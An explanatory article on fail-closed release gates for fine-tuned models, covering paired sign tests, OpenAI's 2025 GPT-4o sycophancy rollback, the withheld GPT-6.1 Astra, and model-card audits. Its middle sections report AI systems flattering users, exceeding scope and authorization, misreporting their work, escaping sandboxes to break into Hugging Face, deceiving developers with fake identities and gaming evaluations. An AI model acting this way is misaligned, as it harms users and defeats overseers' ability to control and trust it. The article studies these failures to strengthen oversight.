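# Fail-closed release gates for fine-tuned models

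## What a release gate decides and what evidence it needs

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a company might train a general model on ten thousand of its own customer-service conversations so that the model's answers use the right product names and format. Training software saves the model's parameters to disk at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. At the end of a run, a person or a script picks one checkpoint as the candidate for release. The model already in use is the incumbent, and promotion means making the candidate the model that users or other systems receive.

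A release gate is a rule, usually applied by software, that allows or refuses a model's promotion. It is needed because a finished training run is weak evidence that the model is usable. *Release Gates*, part of the documentation for Picochat, a toolkit for training small language models, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: training completed, the evaluation produced a score, and the model is releasable. The first two can be true even when the model should not be used.

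When the gate refuses a candidate, the incumbent stays in place. Refusal does little harm if the incumbent works well, because users lose only the improvement the candidate would have brought, and only until a candidate passes. A team launching its first model has no incumbent, so refusal leaves users with no model at all. If the incumbent has a serious fault that the candidate repairs, users are exposed to that fault for as long as the gate refuses. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) builds its whole procedure on keeping the exact incumbent and returning it whenever the evidence for a candidate falls short.

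### From a report to a decision

A gate can be treated as a function that takes an evaluation report and a policy and returns a decision to promote or refuse the model. Some gates can also pass the case to a person or ask for more data. The policy lists the required checks and their pass marks, and the gate's owner writes it before the results arrive. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, a guide to the gate command in the company's evaluation software, describes a gate that takes the results of two models and a policy file and returns a verdict.

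The policy has to be separate from the report. If a gate only checks that every result in the report is a pass, anyone can clear it by deleting a failing result. *H-CRSPV* (2026), a paper on release pipelines for large language models, calls this problem "Semantic Omission under Valid Evidence", meaning that every submitted item is valid but the release still lacks a required statement. The paper proposes that an authority set the list of obligations at the start, so that the party submitting the evidence cannot shorten it.

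Each required check has either passed, failed, or never been run. A check counts as never run if the test job crashed, the results file is unreadable, the judge (a model or person that labels answers, for example as safe or unsafe) was unavailable, or nobody wrote the test. In all of these cases, the result is unknown.

Here is an invented report on a customer-service model, with good task scores and nothing under safety.

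| Required check | Result | State |
|---|---|---|
| Files and settings match the declared run | They match | Passed |
| No test questions in the training data | None found | Passed |
| More accurate than the incumbent on 100 new questions | Candidate 78, incumbent 70 | Passed |
| Refuses harmful requests | (empty) | Not run |

A gate could refuse promotion if any required check failed and promote otherwise. The report contains no failure, so the candidate would go live. This gate fails open, meaning that it allows promotion when a required result is missing or unreadable. A gate could instead promote only if every required check passed. Only three of the four passed, so the incumbent would stay. This gate fails closed, meaning that it refuses promotion when a required result is missing or unreadable.

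Fail-open and fail-closed gates make the same decision whenever all the checks run. A team can therefore use a fail-open gate for months without seeing a problem, until the safety job crashes and the gate treats the missing result as a pass.

A fail-closed gate can block a candidate without evidence that it is dangerous, so a blocked candidate may be perfectly good. Recording "failed" separately from "not run" is useful even though both block promotion, because developers need to work on the model in the first case and run the test in the second. NVIDIA uses different labels for these two cases and a third for benchmarks with too little data to judge.

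The term "fail-closed" comes from security engineering. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes the opposite, failing open, as falling back to a less secure state than others available when an error occurs. According to the entry, designers do this to "fail functional" and save on administration and support, but it leaves administrators with a false sense of security.

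The wish is understandable, though, because failing closed can do real damage where there is no fallback. Gatekeeper is a tool that checks requests to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines under common management) against the owner's rules. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains that, by default, requests go through unchecked when Gatekeeper is unreachable, and that changing one setting blocks them instead. It also explains that the cluster can then get stuck if someone deletes all its machines, because Gatekeeper goes down with them. Restarting Gatekeeper requires a new machine, but the cluster can't add one without Gatekeeper's approval. A model gate mostly avoids this problem when a working incumbent is in place, because the incumbent keeps serving users while the gate is broken.

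A gate can also fail open by accident. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, when a filter skips a whole workflow, its required checks stay "Pending" and block the merge, but when a condition skips a single job inside a workflow, the job reports "Success". A job that is skipped because it depends on a failed job may not block the merge either. If a team runs its safety tests in such a job, an earlier failure could disable the requirement. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes but dropped the plan, partly because skipping could then bypass a required check, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*.

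### Four kinds of check

The rows of the invented report cover four different kinds of checks. A setup check confirms that the run, its files and its configuration match their description. A signal-quality check confirms that the measurement is reliable, with enough items, no leaked test data, and a working judge and test system. A safety check looks for harmful output from the fine-tuned model and for requests it should refuse but no longer does. A behaviour check covers how the model acts in ordinary use, including task quality, honesty and flattery.

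Some pipelines run the setup checks before training begins to save on computing costs. For someone reading a report, it matters more that passing one kind of check implies little about another. Picochat's *Contamination and Honesty Checks* notes that a clean result makes it less likely that obvious leakage inflated the score, but the score can still be weak.

### What held-out, paired and safety evidence can show

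Held-out evidence means results on examples that were not used to train or choose the candidate. A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so only new examples show whether what it learned carries over. Similarly, if a team tries twenty checkpoints on the same 100 questions and submits the best one, part of its score is luck on those questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the candidate using only development data, then freeze it before opening a separate set for the release decision.

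A held-out score of 78 doesn't show whether users would be better off with the candidate than with the incumbent. To determine that, the gate needs paired evidence, which compares the two models' results on each test item. This shows losses that can't be seen in the total scores. A rise from 70 to 78 could come from gaining eight questions and losing none, or from gaining twenty and losing twelve, and customers may ask those twelve every day.

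Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Both models tend to get hard questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies less than it would if the scores were independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for optimised versions of a model, which typically disagree with the original on about a tenth of items. With accuracy near 50%, an analyst who treats the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, and can dismiss a real decline as noise.

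None of this measures harmful behavior. Fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken the refusals the original developer trained in, and an exam of customer-service questions would not detect the change because it contains no harmful requests. Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters, so the candidate needs its own safety tests, even if the original model was tested. Pairing results prompt by prompt is useful here too. Han, Jung and Lee point out in *SURE* that an update can raise the total safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed.

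### The exact sign test

Even with paired results, a release gate needs a rule for telling an improvement from luck, and the sign test is the simplest good one. Here are the 100 questions from the invented report, grouped by which models answered them correctly.

| | Incumbent right | Incumbent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 68 | 10 |
| Candidate wrong | 2 | 20 |

An item is discordant if one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Of the 12 discordant items here, the candidate got 10 right and 2 wrong. If the two models were equally accurate on questions of this sort, each discordant item would be equally likely to favor either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often 12 fair tosses would give 10 or more heads.

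Twelve tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences. Of these, 66 contain exactly ten heads, 12 contain eleven, and 1 contains twelve. So

$$p = \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 0.019.$$

If the models were equal, a result at least this favourable to the candidate would turn up about once in 52 comparisons. That rate is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so a gate with that threshold would accept the improvement as demonstrated. The rate is often misread as the probability that the models are equal. The test is one-sided because only wins for the candidate count as evidence for promotion. Kübler and colleagues use the same test in the opposite direction, to detect a model that has got worse.

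The p-value calculation leaves out the 88 items on which the models agree because they carry no information about which model is better. The candidate's accuracy is (68 + 10)/100 and the incumbent's is (68 + 2)/100. The 68 items both got right cancel in the difference, leaving (10 − 2)/100, and the 20 both got wrong add nothing to either accuracy. Agreed items affect only the size of the gap relative to the whole exam. If the exam had 1,000 questions and the candidate still had 10 wins and 2 losses, the gap would shrink from 8 percentage points to 0.8, but p would stay at 0.019. The p-value therefore has to be read alongside the accuracies, because it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

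Ignoring the pairing would have changed the verdict. An unpaired test comparing 78% with 70%, which treats the scores as coming from two separate sets of 100 questions, gives a one-sided p of about 0.10.

This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947). In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) confirm that its rate of false alarms never exceeds the chosen level. But across 9,595 scenarios with a nominal level of 5%, the two-sided version gave false alarms only about 2% of the time on average, so it misses real differences it could have caught. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In the example, that gives 46/4,096, or about 0.011. The mid-p version lacks the guarantee, although its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. When the incumbent model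 is good, missing an improvement does little harm, so the stricter exact test seems the better choice for a release gate.

With too few discordant items, the test cannot reach significance. Four wins out of four give p = 1/16, or 0.0625, so a candidate needs at least five discordant items to pass at the 0.05 threshold. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) uses the test in the gate of a system that trains models on problems they set themselves, and calculates that a candidate needs 9 wins out of 10, or 12 out of 15. A candidate that falls short has not been shown to be either better or equal, so some gates test against a tolerance, the largest drop that the owner has agreed in advance to accept.

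The coin-toss argument also fails if one model's mistakes determined which questions went into the exam. Schröder's first exam, for example, consisted of 889 small programs whose output the original model had failed to predict in four attempts each. On a later run the original model got 12 of them right, so a new model could do worse than it on at most 12 questions. After one round of training, the four new models beat it with p-values below 10⁻²¹. Schröder then drew a second exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the original model's answers. On that exam, average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, and none of the four models passed the statistical test.

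Even a sound result applies only to the two models compared. When Schröder retrained one of his models on identical data with a different random seed, the two versions disagreed on 144 items of the fresh exam and split them 87 to 57 (p = 0.0077). A release gate can still use such a result because it accepts or refuses one particular checkpoint, but the same p-value would be poor evidence that the training method had improved.

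## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025 and the GPT-6.1 Astra model it held back in 2026

A statistical test can compare two models only on what someone chose to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the review the update had passed.

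### What OpenAI changed in the model

Each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses signals that measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

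The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also increased sycophancy. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

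Good results for separate changes are therefore weak evidence about the model that combines them. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to catch the problem.

### Which evidence could stop the launch

For the review, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used prepared datasets to measure the candidate's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations tested whether it met the company's safety bar. Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Models that might be at the frontier of capability also go through checks for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons,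 and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find faults.

Only the safety evaluations are described as able to block a launch, and they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It was extending its tests of hallucination (stating made-up facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet brought that work into the release process.

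| Evidence | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, mostly on malicious use | No failure reported | Could block |
| Hallucination and deception tests | Not reported | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Favoured launch |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Favoured launch |
| Expert testers | Some found the model slightly off | Considered, then outweighed |
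| Sycophancy evaluation | No such test in the process | None |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update on these impressions alone, when the evaluations and the A/B test both looked good. OpenAI launched the update, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

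The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the update had just been trained to improve. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the A/B test for the same reason. Although the test conversations were new, this measure was not independent of the training. OpenAI said only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

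The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The previous version was still good enough to serve everyone, so refusing the update a week earlier would have done little harm.

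### Would a check for missing sections have caught it?

OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update had two problems that need different fixes. It didn't require a sycophancy test, so nobody had to explain why there was no result. Testers raised doubts, but the review gave them no way to block the release. Requiring more tests would fix only the first problem. If OpenAI had added a sycophancy test but made it advisory, it could still have favored the A/B results over a bad score, as it favored them over the testers' doubts.

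A gate that only checks for missing sections would have promoted the April update, because sycophancy was not on the list of required results. Failing closed doesn't help if the gate's owner never thought to require a check, and the authority that sets the list under the *H-CRSPV* proposal could also overlook one.

However, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If the gate's list of required tests had come from the Model Spec, with at least one test for each behaviour it discourages, the report would have had an empty row for sycophancy, and a fail-closed gate would have blocked the update.

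This rule might have stopped every update until someone wrote the missing tests, because OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations did not yet account for some areas of model behaviour. A team in a hurry could also fill the row with a poor test, which would meet the requirement but might still miss the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations already included personality, which is close to sycophancy, but they were not broad or deep enough to detect the fault.

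A simpler gate could require the expert testers' explicit approval and treat any unresolved doubt as a lack of approval. It could catch sycophancy without anyone having to list it in advance. This gate would probably have held the April update while someone investigated what felt wrong. It is less certain that the investigation would have found sycophancy, since some of the testers were looking at tone and style.

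### Blocking a launch on an impression

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users could test a model and give feedback before launch. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

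The promise of explicit approval brings the process closer to failing closed, because a launch then needs someone to say that the behaviour is acceptable. But software or an outsider could not yet apply it as a rule, because OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, how serious the objection would have to be, or who would settle a disagreement. OpenAI also described the approval as "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", which it had already done before the April launch.

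One objection to blocking a release on testers' impressions is that it is arbitrary. OpenAI says that the spot checks involve "judgment and taste". Two testers may disagree about the same model, and there is no pass mark for "slightly off". Developers can't easily reproduce the complaint or know when they have fixed it. Any update to a model's personality will feel strange to somebody who knew the old one well, so testers with a veto could hold up good models for a long time. The April case is also poor evidence that testers are reliable, because people studied it only after the launch had gone wrong. Judging their reliability would require knowing how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, a figure OpenAI's account doesn't include.

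Launching the GPT-4o update was also a judgement, because somebody had to decide that good ratings meant a good model. OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. It also points out that hands-on testing had always counted in red teaming and high-level safety checks, so using it to judge ordinary behaviour extended an existing practice.

A block can also be temporary. The gate's owner could name the testers in advance and ask each of them for an approval or a written objection with example conversations. An objection would hold the candidate until someone answered it with a test or a recorded reason for overruling it. A tester who thought the model too eager to please could supply ten conversations, and a colleague could use them to compare the candidate with the current model. The final decision would then depend much less on taste, and the delay would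 do little harm while the current model works well. This argument is weaker when a model is rejected permanently because a few people dislike its manner.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been out for less than a month. Both models can work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and making many decisions along the way.

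Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each of these behaviours. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

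GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. For example, an agent that lacks access to a file might stop and ask, or it might find another way in. An agent that finds another way in finishes more tasks, so it would do better on a gate that measured only task completion. It might also do better on a gate that averaged everything into one score, since the gain in persistence could offset the loss in restraint. Scope needs its own pass mark to prevent this.

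GPT-6 Astra was also harder for a new model to match on OpenAI's own tests than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Jain spoke of a "bar", which could mean a fixed score, the incumbent's score or a judgement based on both.

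OpenAI mostly used results on deception to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 a poor result on how GPT-6.1 Astra reports its own work helped stop the model's release. OpenAI held it back a day before its developer conference, despite an improvement that users would have noticed. The company acted as it had promised in May 2025. But it had run the tests and the results were bad, so even a fail-open gate with the same tests would have blocked the model. The decision is good evidence that behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence of what the company would do if a behaviour test had never been run.

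OpenAI's decision to delay a training run that summer comes closer to failing closed. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The lack of evidence was enough to delay the run, without anyone having to show that it was dangerous. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

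Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra left users with GPT-6 Astra, which had its own problems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute released on the day of the announcement. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was its most aligned model to date. Keeping GPT-6 Astra was still the better choice if GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope. But a team that falls back on an older model should keep testing it, because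 new tests can expose faults that the model's release review missed.

### Safety reviews between stages

OpenAI set out its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. It can then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and later to external deployment, where people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

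The review assesses whether the model and its safeguards together provide enough protection for what the model can do and what it can reach. In research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot fully rely on the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. Internal deployment gives a model access to much more. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Sandboxing then protects less, and the model's own conduct matters more. A test result that is good enough for a sandbox might therefore be too weak for a public release.

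GPT-6.1 Astra may be in that position. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for shipping them to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

Earlier reviews are useful because a release gate comes too late to prevent some harms. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. On 20 September 2026, another model, still in training, used a configuration error to bypass its network isolation and gain limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced what its safety overview calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

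OpenAI also says in the November post that it has introduced safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The guidelines include blocking thresholds related to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

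A safety case could have helped with the GPT-4o update in a way that a checklist could not. It requires the team to argue that the model is fit for its use, rather than just fill in every row, and a reviewer can ask about a behaviour that nobody listed. A reviewer in April 2025 might have asked what would happen when a distressed user sought the model's agreement. The method still depends on someone thinking of the question and having the authority to reject the model if the answer is poor.

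### What outsiders can see of the thresholds

OpenAI publishes a good deal about the tests it runs on models it releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including one test with a broken search tool. It also covers alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory. The later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

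Much less is public about the model that OpenAI held back. Jain named the two behaviours that fell short, but the reported statement doesn't include scores, pass marks or how far the model had slipped. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a threshold that OpenAI had written down beforehand or whether senior staff reviewed the results and judged them inadequate.

OpenAI published the system card for its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had also fallen short in the broad area of how a model tells users about its work, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. The drop may have been smaller this time, or within a tolerance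 that the company had agreed in advance, or OpenAI may have decided that other improvements made up for it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot check whether OpenAI applied the same rule to both models. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time.

The public documents also leave some doubt about who can overrule a refusal. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In its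 November post, OpenAI says only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. This wording does not commit the company to a review by either body in any particular case.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company made the decision alone. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to its competitor Anthropic. Jackson wants a regulatory framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A regulator would need scores for both the candidate model and the one it would replace, and a pass mark that the developer could not change after seeing those scores.

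## Model cards and safety reports: what is left out when a section is optional

Most of what outsiders know about a model comes from documents that its developer chose to publish. The most common is the model card, a file that describes a model's data, uses, limits and test results. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, recommends in *Model Cards* that a card cover intended uses, limitations, biases and training settings. But an author can leave out any section or publish a model with no card at all, so the site is a good place to see what people document when documentation is optional.

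### What the audits found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of model cards, using Hugging Face data from October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation.

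Four later audits used different samples and methods. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined models that were ready to use, with or without a card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards in detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took the site's 500 most-downloaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool that turns a model's public files into a machine-readable inventory, then counted the filled fields.

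| Audit | Sample | Share with each kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Training 74.3%, limitations 17.4%, evaluation 15.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 models, 2024 | Evaluation 15.9%, risks 2.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Architecture, computing needs and metrics over 90% each, safety evaluation about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 models, January 2026 | Any card 99.6%, safety-specific content 75.2% |
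| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Datasets 39.4%, limitations 16.7%, safety risks 9.8% |

The figures for safety and risk range from 2.2% to 75.2%, partly because popular models have fuller cards and partly because some audits had looser criteria. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, and they criticize many safety sections for containing only a disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", with no supporting test. Mamirov and colleagues also found that many of the safety evaluations in their sample were superficial. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used probably missed some content, since it found no statement of intended use for any model. Because of these differences, the table can't show a trend, but the later audits, like the first, found that authors describe how they built a model more often than what could go wrong with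 it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found that a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A shorter card can be reasonable for a fine-tuned model, because it usually keeps its parent's architecture and the author can link to the existing description. However, the parent's safety results may not apply to the fine-tuned model.

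In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of added parameters) derived from four small base models. After a keyword filter, a language model classified 1,298 of their model cards and marked 147 (11%) as documenting safety.

### Developers' safety reports

Large developers publish longer reports, often called system cards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared the reports of leading companies up to early 2025. Testing a model before safety measures are added shows what harm it could help with if it never refused, and testing it afterwards shows whether the released version does refuse. Most companies reported only one of these two kinds of test, according to the same researchers' summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025).

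Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities but didn't report how well the released version refused. Meta wrote one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for V3. OpenAI reported tests of o1 both with and without safeguards, but when it released Deep Research, a tool powered by o3, it promised to publish the system card later.

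Testing a model only before or only after safety measures are added can mislead. Bowen and colleagues gave o1 and GPT-4o questions about weapons-relevant chemistry, and both answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The test before safety measures is often more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning can undo refusals. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting their data, but it had reported only how the model behaved with its refusals intact.

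Reporting remained patchy in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes system cards that mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods, and cites analyses that found that reporting quality had declined. In July, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on risk assessment. The best grade was C+, and four companies got an F. The panel graded the testing as well as the reporting, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a company withheld results.

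Since January 2026, some of this reporting has been compulsory in California. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a report that includes the results of safety assessments (*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, National Law Review, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes nearly all the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

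A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and points to the assessments it published under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, a release gate that required all four tiers would have stopped both launches until someone filled them in.

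### Why authors leave sections out

The simplest explanation is that writing a section takes work and the author loses nothing by skipping it. A Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes to write each detailed card for a trial by Liang and colleagues. In Hugging Face's user research, described in its *Hub documentation*, people found that the section on bias, risks and limitations was the hardest to write and took the longest. If nobody has tested the model for safety, the author also has to do that before writing the section.

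But leaving out documentation may somewhat reduce a model's downloads. After the employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had had little or no documentation, their weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Authors can easily overlook this effect because they never hear from people who leave after finding an empty page.

Deadlines probably matter too, since a team that is running late will finish what the launch requires and postpone the rest. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, which was unfinished at the time of the GPT-4o update, may be an example. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that companies in a hurry treat documentation as secondary, but their audit can't separate this from other causes, such as competing templates and poor coordination between teams.

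Authors may leave out bad results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that laboratories disclose strategically. The evidence from model cards is mixed. Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers who reported an evaluation were more likely to document risks too. But among 789 models on a competitive leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to document risks. Neither finding shows that anyone hid a result, because outsiders can't see the tests that developers didn't publish.

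Medicine offers better evidence because drug companies had to register their trials with the US regulator. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 registered trials with the published literature. Of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive, journals published 37. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative results. Model developers have similar reasons to report selectively, but there is no comparable register to check their reports against.

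Readers could discourage developers from leaving sections empty by avoiding their models, but Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and the amount of safety and governance documentation among the 500 most-downloaded models. These models were all already popular, so sparse documentation could still keep others from becoming popular.

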